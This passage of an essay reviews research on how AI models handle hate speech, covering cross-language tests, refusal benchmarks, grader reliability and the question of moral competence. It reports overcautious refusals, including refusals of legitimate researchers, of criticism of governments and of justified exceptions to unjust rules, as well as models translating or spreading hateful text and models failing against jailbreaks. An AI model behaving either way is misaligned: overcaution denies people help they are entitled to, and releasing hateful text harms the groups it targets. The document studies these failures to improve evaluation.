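ADL warned that its results "capture a moment in time", and the companies have since replaced the models it tested. ADL does not appear to have published a newer edition, and the Index's page on its website is labelled "Beta". The scores are evidence of how the six companies' products behaved in the autumn of 2025, and a school should not rely on them to choose a product today.

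### The same questions in Persian

ADL's *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026, tests newer models but is much smaller. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian, including whether Iran spreads antisemitism and whether Americans were dying for Israel. They repeated each question ten times per model and language. ADL reports 800 replies in total, but the design it describes would produce 640 (8 × 10 × 4 × 2).

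Every model was less likely to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. When a question used a derogatory Persian adjective derived from the word for Jews, Gemini called it an antisemitic trope in English but mostly treated the question as one about international relations in Persian. In English, Grok firmly rejected a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of the American president, but in Persian it denied only the crudest version. A test based on refusals would miss this kind of failure, because the problem was that the replies partly accepted antisemitic ideas.

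Some of the differences between the English and Persian replies had nothing to do with attitudes to Jews. ADL found nearly 300 links in ChatGPT's English replies and none in its Persian ones, and several models wrote in Persian as if the war had not started. A model that lacks information about the war will answer questions about it badly, whatever its safeguards.

The study's weaknesses make it hard to say how large the gap is. ADL did not calculate error rates. It translated the Persian replies into English with another model, had a native speaker check a random sample of 20, and then compared the translations with the English replies by close reading. Machine translation can weaken or distort a firm statement. ADL also says that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, though native speakers reviewed the questions and findings. Its examples of softened answers include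 a Persian reply in which Gemini made its answer conditional on the definition of antisemitism and then applied the Alliance's definition. Readers will disagree about whether that reply is evasive or more accurate than the confident English one.

Im and colleagues found more wrongful refusal in Spanish than in Chinese, and ADL found weaker rejection of antisemitism in Persian than in English. Both errors can vary by language, so a developer cannot assume that an agent's test results in English hold for other languages. According to Jewish Insider, ADL said it used the most recent models available, which matters because Meta had dismissed the 2025 study as a test of an old model.

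### Harmful text in harmless tasks

In a March 2026 study, Chu and colleagues tested how models respond when a user supplies harmful text and asks for help with an ordinary task. They paired each of 1,357 harmful passages with each of nine tasks, which gave 12,213 replies from each of nine models. The passages covered ten categories, including hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content. The researchers then used OpenAI's moderation tool to label each reply as harmful or harmless.

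| Task | Replies labelled harmful, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| Translating | 51.2% |
| Summarising | 40.0% |
| Explaining | 35.2% |
| Turning into a story | 32.5% |
| Polishing | 31.9% |
| Extending | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | 14.5% |
| Writing in a given style | 9.5% |
| Writing on the same topic | 7.1% |

Across the nine tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average rate of harmful replies, 44.8%, and Llama 3 the lowest, 4.3%. Newer models were not stricter. GPT-5.2 produced harmful replies 35.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

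Models processed hateful passages less often than passages in any other category. On average, a hateful passage led to a harmful reply in 0.88 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.81 for graphic violence. Developers may have trained their models harder against hate, but the low figure may also partly reflect harmful replies that the moderation tool missed. In a follow-up with 94 of the hateful passages, human labellers judged that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated every one. In the main experiment, the tool had flagged an average of only 1.3 of that model's nine replies to each hateful passage.

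The follow-up also found that the surrounding text affects whether models translate hateful content. When hateful text made up a tenth of a long document instead of all of it, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations was 32 percentage points higher, and three other models showed similar increases. Placing the hateful passage in the middle of the document often raised the rate as well. A propagandist could exploit this by placing a leaflet among news stories, but a history book with one hateful quotation looks much the same, and someone translating that book needs the quotation translated too.

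Chu and colleagues count all these harmful replies as failures because they hold that a model should stop when it meets harmful material. Im and colleagues assume that a model should comply when asked to rewrite an abusive post. Both studies give a model toxic text with an ordinary instruction, so t(x) = 1, but they disagree about g(x). A model that refused all such requests would have a perfect record in Chu and colleagues' study and a wrongful refusal rate of 100% in Im and colleagues' study.

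It seems wrong to assume that a model always errs when it processes hateful text. A faithful translation of a hateful post has to contain hatred, so the moderation tool will flag it whether it was made for a content moderator or for a recruiter. The 51.2% figure for translation measures how often models released harmful text, not how often releasing it was wrong. The study is more persuasive about tasks that spread or strengthen the material. Few legitimate users need a hateful leaflet polished or rewritten for distribution, so the same labels come much closer to counting real errors for these tasks.

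The remedy that Chu and colleagues tested has the same difficulty. When they told the models to check the supplied text for safety before translating it, five of the six models in the follow-up produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. This shows that the models could recognise the hatred but did not check for it without the instruction. But a moderation service that used this instruction would refuse to translate the posts its users need to read.

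Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ from the ones they used in context and intent. A fairer test would give the model the same passage several times, each with a different purpose, such as once from a platform that reviews reported posts and once from a user who wants to reach more readers. The tester could then measure wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal on identical text, and a model could not do well by reacting to the passage alone.

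### Benchmarks for each error

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It covers wrongful compliance across a dozen kinds of hazard, including hate. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, reports that several leading models received grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. Every model did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The overall grade combines hate with very different dangers, so a developer concerned about hate speech needs the results for that category.

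The best-known benchmark for wrongful refusal is probably *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024). It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a computer process. Because *XSTest* includes both kinds of prompt, a model cannot score well by always refusing or always complying.

More recent results come from *RefusalBench*, which tests 18 leading models on requests about biological research. Its subject is not hate speech, but biologists have a similar problem, since a legitimate question can closely resemble a dangerous one. The benchmark's main measure is Youden's J, which subtracts the wrongful refusal rate from the correct refusal rate:

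J = P(r(y) = 1 | g(x) = 1) − P(r(y) = 1 | g(x) = 0).

J is 0 for a model that refuses everything, 0 for one that refuses nothing, and 1 for a perfect model. In the invented example, the agent that releases 1,000 pieces of hate speech has a J of 0.92, while the one that releases 10,000 has a J of 0.46, even though their refusal rates are the same. J treats the two error rates as equally important, which a developer may not want.

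Grok 4.20 had the highest J in *RefusalBench*, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier Claude versions, and it was no better at detecting requests that could serve both good and bad ends. This suggests that the change was mostly an increase in refusals of legitimate researchers. Nine of the 18 models often hedged and then helped anyway, which a test that records only "refused" or "complied" cannot capture.

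Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) also carried the same reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes this to how users access the model rather than to its weights, so a filter may have stopped the requests before the model processed them. Tests for hate speech have the same uncertainty, because their results describe the whole system and may change when an operator accesses the same model another way.

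An acceptable average can also hide whom a system refuses. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a study that Meta's Oversight Board published in July. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. More generally, the major systems were more likely to refuse criticism of restrictive governments. Criticism of a ruler is not hate speech under the United Nations definition, so a rule against hate speech does not justify these refusals. They most affect people whose governments already limit what they can say.

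### People and models as graders

All of these figures depend on a judgment about what counts as a refusal or as harmful text. Models usually make that judgment, because people cannot read 12,000 replies from each of nine systems. Im and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 as their grader and checked it against two people on 200 replies. The two people agreed 94.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88. Phi-4 agreed with their joint verdict 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74.

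That is fairly good, but Phi-4 had flagged half of the 200 replies as refusals, while most models in the study refused far less often than that. The balance of the sample matters for graders just as it does for agents. If π is the true refusal rate, a the share of refusals that the grader catches and e the share of compliant replies that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = aπ + e(1 − π).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a grader catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of compliant replies. A model that truly refuses 20% of requests will appear to refuse 22%, which is close enough. A model that refuses 3% will appear to refuse 7.6%, more than twice its true rate. Grading errors therefore do most damage to the results of the best models, and small differences between such models may come from the grader. Testers who have estimated a and e from a sample that people labelled can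 correct the result:

π = (measured rate − e) / (a − e).

The grader in the study by Chu and colleagues was less reliable. They had people label 600 replies and compared several automatic tools with those labels. The better tools, including OpenAI's, matched the labels about 80% of the time. The researchers stopped using automatic tools for the follow-up experiments because changing the length or mixture of a text also changed how the tools labelled it.

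A model used as a grader also needs a definition to apply. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* tested eight open-source models that were given a written definition as their policy, and all eight did better with a prompt that guided them through it step by step. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a grader to follow a particular rule, but it also means that one grader could correctly apply the Alliance's definition, another could correctly apply the Jerusalem Declaration, and the two could mark the same reply differently.

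Human labels are not a neutral standard either. The two annotators of the 600 replies agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, but the passages behind those replies came from a model told to answer harmful questions, so many cases were probably blatant. Agreement falls when the question is subtle, as it did for annotators judging whether a chatbot's reply agreed with the previous remark. Annotators with similar backgrounds can also agree because they miss the same things, and those in the follow-up were computer scientists with experience in machine-learning safety. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that people who held more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so the choice of annotators can change which replies count as errors.

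When annotators disagree because some of them misread the instructions, discussion can resolve it, and both studies used discussion or a joint verdict to do so. Sometimes they disagree because the case is hard. Suppose a deaf comedian requests a joke about deaf audiences, and three of five annotators judge the result acceptable. A benchmark that keeps only the majority verdict will count any refusal as an error, though two of the five would have refused too. The tester could instead record the split, and either leave such requests out of both error rates or report them separately.

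## Whether correct refusals show moral competence

Some requests are much clearer than the deaf comedian's. Suppose an agent writes a leaflet telling neighbours to drive out a Roma family, then refuses to help a historian who studies such leaflets. An agent that cannot tell when to withhold hateful content seems to lack a basic part of moral competence. An agent that handles both requests correctly is harder to judge, because a machine might do that without any moral competence.

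Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, while moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations, such as what the leaflet would do to the family. Someone who links correct refusals to moral competence could mean that such refusals are sufficient for competence, necessary for it, or only evidence of it.

### Sufficient, necessary or only evidence

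Correct refusals are not sufficient to show moral competence. A program that blocks every message containing a listed slur will refuse many requests for hateful leaflets, and so will a program that refuses everything. Even an agent that handles every request for hate speech correctly might give terrible advice about a dying parent's will.

Correct refusals are more plausibly necessary for moral competence than sufficient for it. Suppose a woman understands that a leaflet calls people vermin because of their religion, knows that it is about to go through letter boxes and sees nothing to object to. She is missing something basic, however kind she is to her friends. But an agent can reply wrongly without having that defect. It may miss a coded insult because it was trained on too little Persian, or a separate classifier may overrule its correct judgment, as could happen with the novelist's scene.

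In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay on his research group's work, Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. An agent with only analytical competence could explain why the leaflet is wrong and still write it. Practical competence therefore requires recognising when to withhold hateful text, at least in clear cases where the agent understands the text.

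How much evidence a correct reply provides depends on how often an incompetent agent would give the same reply. By Bayes' rule,

odds of competence after the reply = odds before × P(reply | competent) / P(reply | not competent).

A correct refusal is good evidence of moral competence only alongside correct compliance with a request that looks much the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competent agent refuses 99% of requests for a leaflet full of slurs and a slur filter refuses 98%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a refusal is almost no evidence of competence. Now suppose the tester submits one hateful post twice, once for a moderator who needs a translation and once for a propagandist who wants to post it in a second language. If a competent agent gets both right 90% of the time and a filter does so 2% of the time, the ratio is 45, and getting both right would raise the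 odds that a system is competent from 1 to 4 to about 11 to 1.

### What the Haas roadmap asks of a test

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, February 2026) is based on the distinction between performance and competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that researchers had credited models with moral expertise because their advice was plausible, although nobody had tests for the capacity itself. He does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

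The roadmap identifies three difficulties in testing for moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the first, the facsimile problem, as the possibility that a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions designed to prevent a model from relying on its ability to guess the answer people hope to hear. Preference training can strengthen that ability, as *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes.

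Refusals of hate speech are easy to imitate. The web is full of short paragraphs about dignity and respect, and OpenAI has published its approved reply to the request for reasons to put Christians in camps. A model that gives a similar reply may have learned it from that example. Haas and colleagues also warn of brittleness, where small changes in a question's form can change the answer. In one case they cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers when they had to choose from a list than when they replied briefly in their own words. A tester could ask an agent whether a moderator should receive a translation, then request the translation in a separate conversation. If the agent says yes and then refuses, it isn't acting on the principle it stated.

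The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations interact in one decision. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday doesn't matter. For a hateful text, the relevant considerations include who wrote it, who will read it, how many copies will circulate and whether the user already has it. One consideration can also change how much another matters. A request for a hundred examples makes a propagandist more worrying, but an engineer testing a detector has an obvious use for them. A test that varies one consideration at a time could miss these interactions.

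Pluralism is the third difficulty. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in morality between cultures and domains, and says that the researchers see a possible need for a global initiative to develop culturally specific tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead emphasizes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. Both problems affect judgments about hate speech. People disagree about reclaimed slurs and about when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic. A model might also argue to one user for strict limits on speech and to the next for almost none, merely because they worded their questions differently.

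Variation of the first kind isn't always a failure. An agent that follows local law on Holocaust denial will answer differently in Berlin and Chicago, but it can give the same reason in both places. An agent whose standard changes with the wording of the question can't justify its different answers this way.

### Tests that do most of the work for the model

Most tests of moral competence describe a situation that the test writer has already simplified. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this removes a large part of the task. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, chooses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a dilemma, so a model need not work out which details matter. Kilov and colleagues call the ability to do this moral sensitivity. They also object to scoring only the verdict. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers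 to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, so its predictions would not prove that it could reason mathematically. Predicting people's moral verdicts likewise does not prove moral reasoning.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to search for moral details. Sixty-eight evaluated the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. About half asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

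A hate speech test can have all these faults. The prompt "a racist asks for a hateful leaflet" already labels the speaker racist and the text hateful, so a refusal shows only that the model can reproduce the conventional verdict. A real user may send a draft newsletter with one hateful paragraph on page three, which the model has to identify without such labels.

Kilov and colleagues divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement and noticing what further information is needed. They ran two experiments. In the first, six language models and 22 members of the public answered 12 cases from published datasets. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

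No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and several did better. But these cases might have been in the models' training data, so for the second experiment the researchers made 12 new ones from unpublished accounts. They removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features in with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors.

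The table gives the results for identifying relevant features. It converts the researchers' estimates into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the public's, so 50% would be a tie.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
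| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. That describes Claude's result, but half of the models did not score significantly below the public, and the philosophers did no better than the public. The models' answers matched the human ones on giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, even in the new cases. The second experiment also changed several things at once, so the irrelevant details may not fully explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that assessors may have reacted to style as well as substance. Also, 12 cases about personal relationships are a narrow basis for conclusions about hate speech.

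Later work suggests the opposite. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models and found that irrelevant material changed how many features they listed but not the moral content of the lists. According to Lazar, who took part in both projects, the new test had 1,000 cases, and the distractions included surrounding chat transcripts. He says that models now "see right through the noise", but acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones. The noise did completely confuse one very small model.

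Lazar is similarly optimistic about reasoning. The benchmark *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) scores a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusion, using criteria that philosophers wrote for each case. Lazar reports that the best models met about 60 to 70% of the weighted criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), he and a colleague had the models write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done, and the models scored up to 89%. The low scores on *MoReBench* may therefore have come partly from giving the models a different task from the philosophers'.

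Together these results make it risky to say that current models cannot recognise what matters in a written case. But the results concern analytical competence, and a model that writes an excellent list of considerations about a hateful leaflet may still ignore them when a user asks it to write such a leaflet.

### Recognising a reason and refusing anyway

In *Blind Refusal* (April 2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar studied the gap between recognising a reason and acting on it. They tested how models respond when a user wants help getting round a rule that does not deserve obedience. They had a model write 1,290 such requests and checked them with automated filters and human reviewers. In some, the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, as when a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censors. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or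 the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Control requests concerned rules that were fair and properly applied.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, without a system prompt, and had GPT-5.4 classify the replies. Of 19,430 replies about rules that did not deserve obedience, 14,650, or 75.4%, declined to help. That figure includes replies that offered sympathy and general information but left the user unable to do what he had asked about. When the user wanted to evade a fair rule, models helped only 4.2% of the time, so they made some distinction between good and bad rules. Models also declined 59.6% of the requests that required no dangerous knowledge, so the need for such knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

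The model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the replies about bad rules and in more than half of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often do the relevant moral reasoning but that it does not affect their decision. Lazar blames the later stages of training, and OpenAI's Model Spec in particular, for making models too deferential to authority.

The evidence that models recognise a rule's defects is weaker than the evidence that they refuse. Human reviewers agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5.4 about whether a model had helped, but found that GPT-5.4 overcounted replies that engaged with the rule's defects. A reply also counted as engaged if the model considered the user's objection and rejected it. In such cases, some models may have recognised a possible defect and honestly concluded that the rule should stand, though the researchers had tried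 to keep only cases where the injustice was obvious.

A model can be more willing to help without having better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair ones. The difference, 24.5 points, is slightly larger than the average of about 20, but Pattison and colleagues describe the model as more permissive and not more discriminating. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests to evade bad rules. Claude and Gemini did best, though neither helped often with evading bad rules and rarely with evading fair ones.

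Wrongful refusals of hateful requests could have the same cause. A rule against hate speech is good but has justified exceptions, such as when a moderator needs a translation. Of the four kinds of defect, models helped least often when the user had a good reason for an exception, helping in 22.7% of cases. An agent might likewise acknowledge that the moderator has a legitimate job, explain the difference between use and mention, and still decline to translate.

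But the study did not test requests for hate speech, and its results may not carry over. Helping someone break a landlord's unfair rule can expose that person to punishment, whereas translating a post for a moderator breaks no rule. Hateful text also threatens people outside the conversation, which gives an agent a reason for caution that an absurd workplace rule does not. Some requests involve both hate speech and an unfair rule. For example, a platform's filter might keep deleting a woman's replies because they quote the abuse she is answering, and she might ask an agent how to get them past the filter. Based on the study, a refusal seems likely. The study provides much less evidence about whether a model would translate the abuse for her, and none about how often models supply hateful text to people who should not have it.

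### A test made of matched requests

A tester can investigate hate speech directly with requests that differ in one respect at a time. The tester could start with a short post that calls the members of a religious group vermin and urges landlords not to house them. In one version, a moderator reviewing reported posts asks for a translation to compare with the platform's policy. In another, a recruiter asks for a translation for his organisation to post on a neighbourhood forum.

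The tester then keeps each purpose the same and changes the group, for example from Muslims to Sikhs or Christians. The insult has to fit every group equally well. A conspiracy theory about Jewish bankers becomes nonsense when it is about Methodists, so a model that treats the two versions differently isn't necessarily biased. The developer's rule should also protect the groups equally, or a difference in the answers may come from the rule.

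The next detail is an irrelevant one, such as the weather on the day the post appeared or the colour of the moderator's office. Some details only look irrelevant, such as a leaflet's print run of 5,000, which matters even though the colour of its paper doesn't. It also helps to include a version in which the recruiter asks for the same message in polite language, since an agent that reacts only to abusive words will tend to allow it.

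| Change | Agent that responds to reasons | Agent that matches keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Same post, different purpose | Translates for the moderator, declines for the recruiter | Gives both the same reply |
| Same purpose, different group | Gives the same reply | May change its reply when the group's name changes |
| Irrelevant detail added | Gives the same reply | May change its reply if the detail contains a trigger word |
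| Recruiter's message made polite | Still declines | Often complies |

The most informative figure is the purpose effect, the refusal rate for recruiters minus the refusal rate for moderators, which is Youden's J for a matched pair. In an invented example, an agent that refuses 96% of recruiters and 4% of moderators has a purpose effect of 92 points, while one that refuses 70% and 68% has an effect of 2 points. The pattern to look for is a high purpose effect with refusal rates that stay nearly equal when the group or irrelevant details change. Detecting small differences requires large samples. If an agent refuses about 10% of moderators, 100 separate requests for each of two groups give a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points on the difference, and 1,000 for each reduce it to less than three.

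An agent could still pass by responding only to the word "moderator". The tester should include a user who calls himself a moderator but wants the post made more persuasive, and another who never uses the word but mentions a queue of reports and a numbered policy. Those clues can also be scattered through a long message to test moral sensitivity, which Kilov and colleagues thought most tests left out. Another version should omit the user's purpose. Asking about the purpose and simply translating the post are both reasonable in that case, so this version should have more than one correct answer.

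A series of requests that differ in the strength of one feature can test whether the agent's judgements are consistent. For an experiment called "Incoherent Values", Lazar and two colleagues wrote sets of seven statements in which one important feature grew steadily stronger. They compared each statement repeatedly with the same alternatives, to see whether a model's preference for it grew steadily too. The best models scored between 70 and 80%, against 10% for a model without the later stages of training. For hate speech, the tester could ask for help preparing the recruiter's post for one reader, then ten, then a thousand. An agent may reasonably refuse all of these requests, but if it refuses to help when the post is for ten readers and agrees when it is for a thousand, the size of the audience isn't affecting its answer as it should.

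A tester can check the agent's explanations in the same way. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as binding in similar cases. If an agent says it declined because the recruiter planned to distribute the translation, the tester can remove the plan and ask again. If the agent still refuses but gives another reason, the first reason probably didn't produce the refusal.

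Disputed cases need a different standard. Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether the agent's verdict falls within the range that reasonable people accept, whether the agent can justify it, and whether the agent judges similar cases consistently. Two agents could disagree about the deaf comedian's joke and both pass. An agent that wrote the leaflet against the Roma family would fail, because no reasonable view permits that.

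### Obedience, understanding and reliability

One objection is that an agent that refuses correctly may only be obeying its developer. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, finds that the company often builds in its own judgements through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Claude can disagree or refuse harmful requests, but some other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment. On this view, the moral judgement behind a correct refusal belongs largely to the company.

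People also learn their morals from others, and following a policy can take competence. A nurse who applies her hospital's privacy rules shows competence when she knows what the rules are for and notices a case they don't cover. A tester can look for the same ability by giving an agent a defective rule. If an operator's list of protected groups accidentally leaves out Roma and a user requests a leaflet against them, an agent that only obeys the list will write it. A rule without an exception for fiction tests whether the agent refuses legitimate requests. The agent might follow the rule and turn a novelist away, but a competent one could at least say that the rule seems to serve no purpose in her case. Developers have good reasons not to want an agent that overrides every rule it judges to be defective, so refusing the novelist is weak evidence of incompetence.

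A deeper objection is that a system without understanding has no moral competence, whatever it outputs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts this if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which it says current models lack. For example, a language model that declines to write the leaflet feels no concern for the family.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, replies that the older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed systems whose workings people could inspect. He proposes ten functional criteria for language models, including sensitivity to context. The definition May uses is also compatible with this reply. It requires outputs based on morally relevant considerations, and the matched requests can show whether a model's replies depend on those considerations without settling whether it has a mind. Competence in this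 sense is less than we expect of people. It gives no ground for praising or blaming the model, and establishing it takes more evidence than it would for a person. When someone refuses to print a hateful leaflet and explains why, we can assume she would also refuse if the request came as a multiple-choice question, but we have to test whether a model would.

An operator may answer that moral competence doesn't matter, because the people whom a hateful leaflet would demean need agents to withhold it reliably, whatever the reason. For a narrow product this is mostly right. The operator of a homework helper for children can block a long list of words, and may accept that this sometimes turns away a pupil with a question about Nazi propaganda.

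How far people can rely on a general-purpose agent's replies depends partly on the reasons behind them. No test covers every request that millions of users will send, and an agent that has learned only which words to avoid will fail when hatred is expressed politely or a slur is quoted as evidence. Haas and colleagues argue that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. Lazar adds that external filters do not remove the need for competence, because a filter that distinguishes a moderator from a recruiter has to make the same judgement. But a model can recognise the right reasons and still act on them inconsistently, so an operator needs error rates on realistic requests as well as the matched pairs, which help predict whether those rates will hold for new kinds of request.
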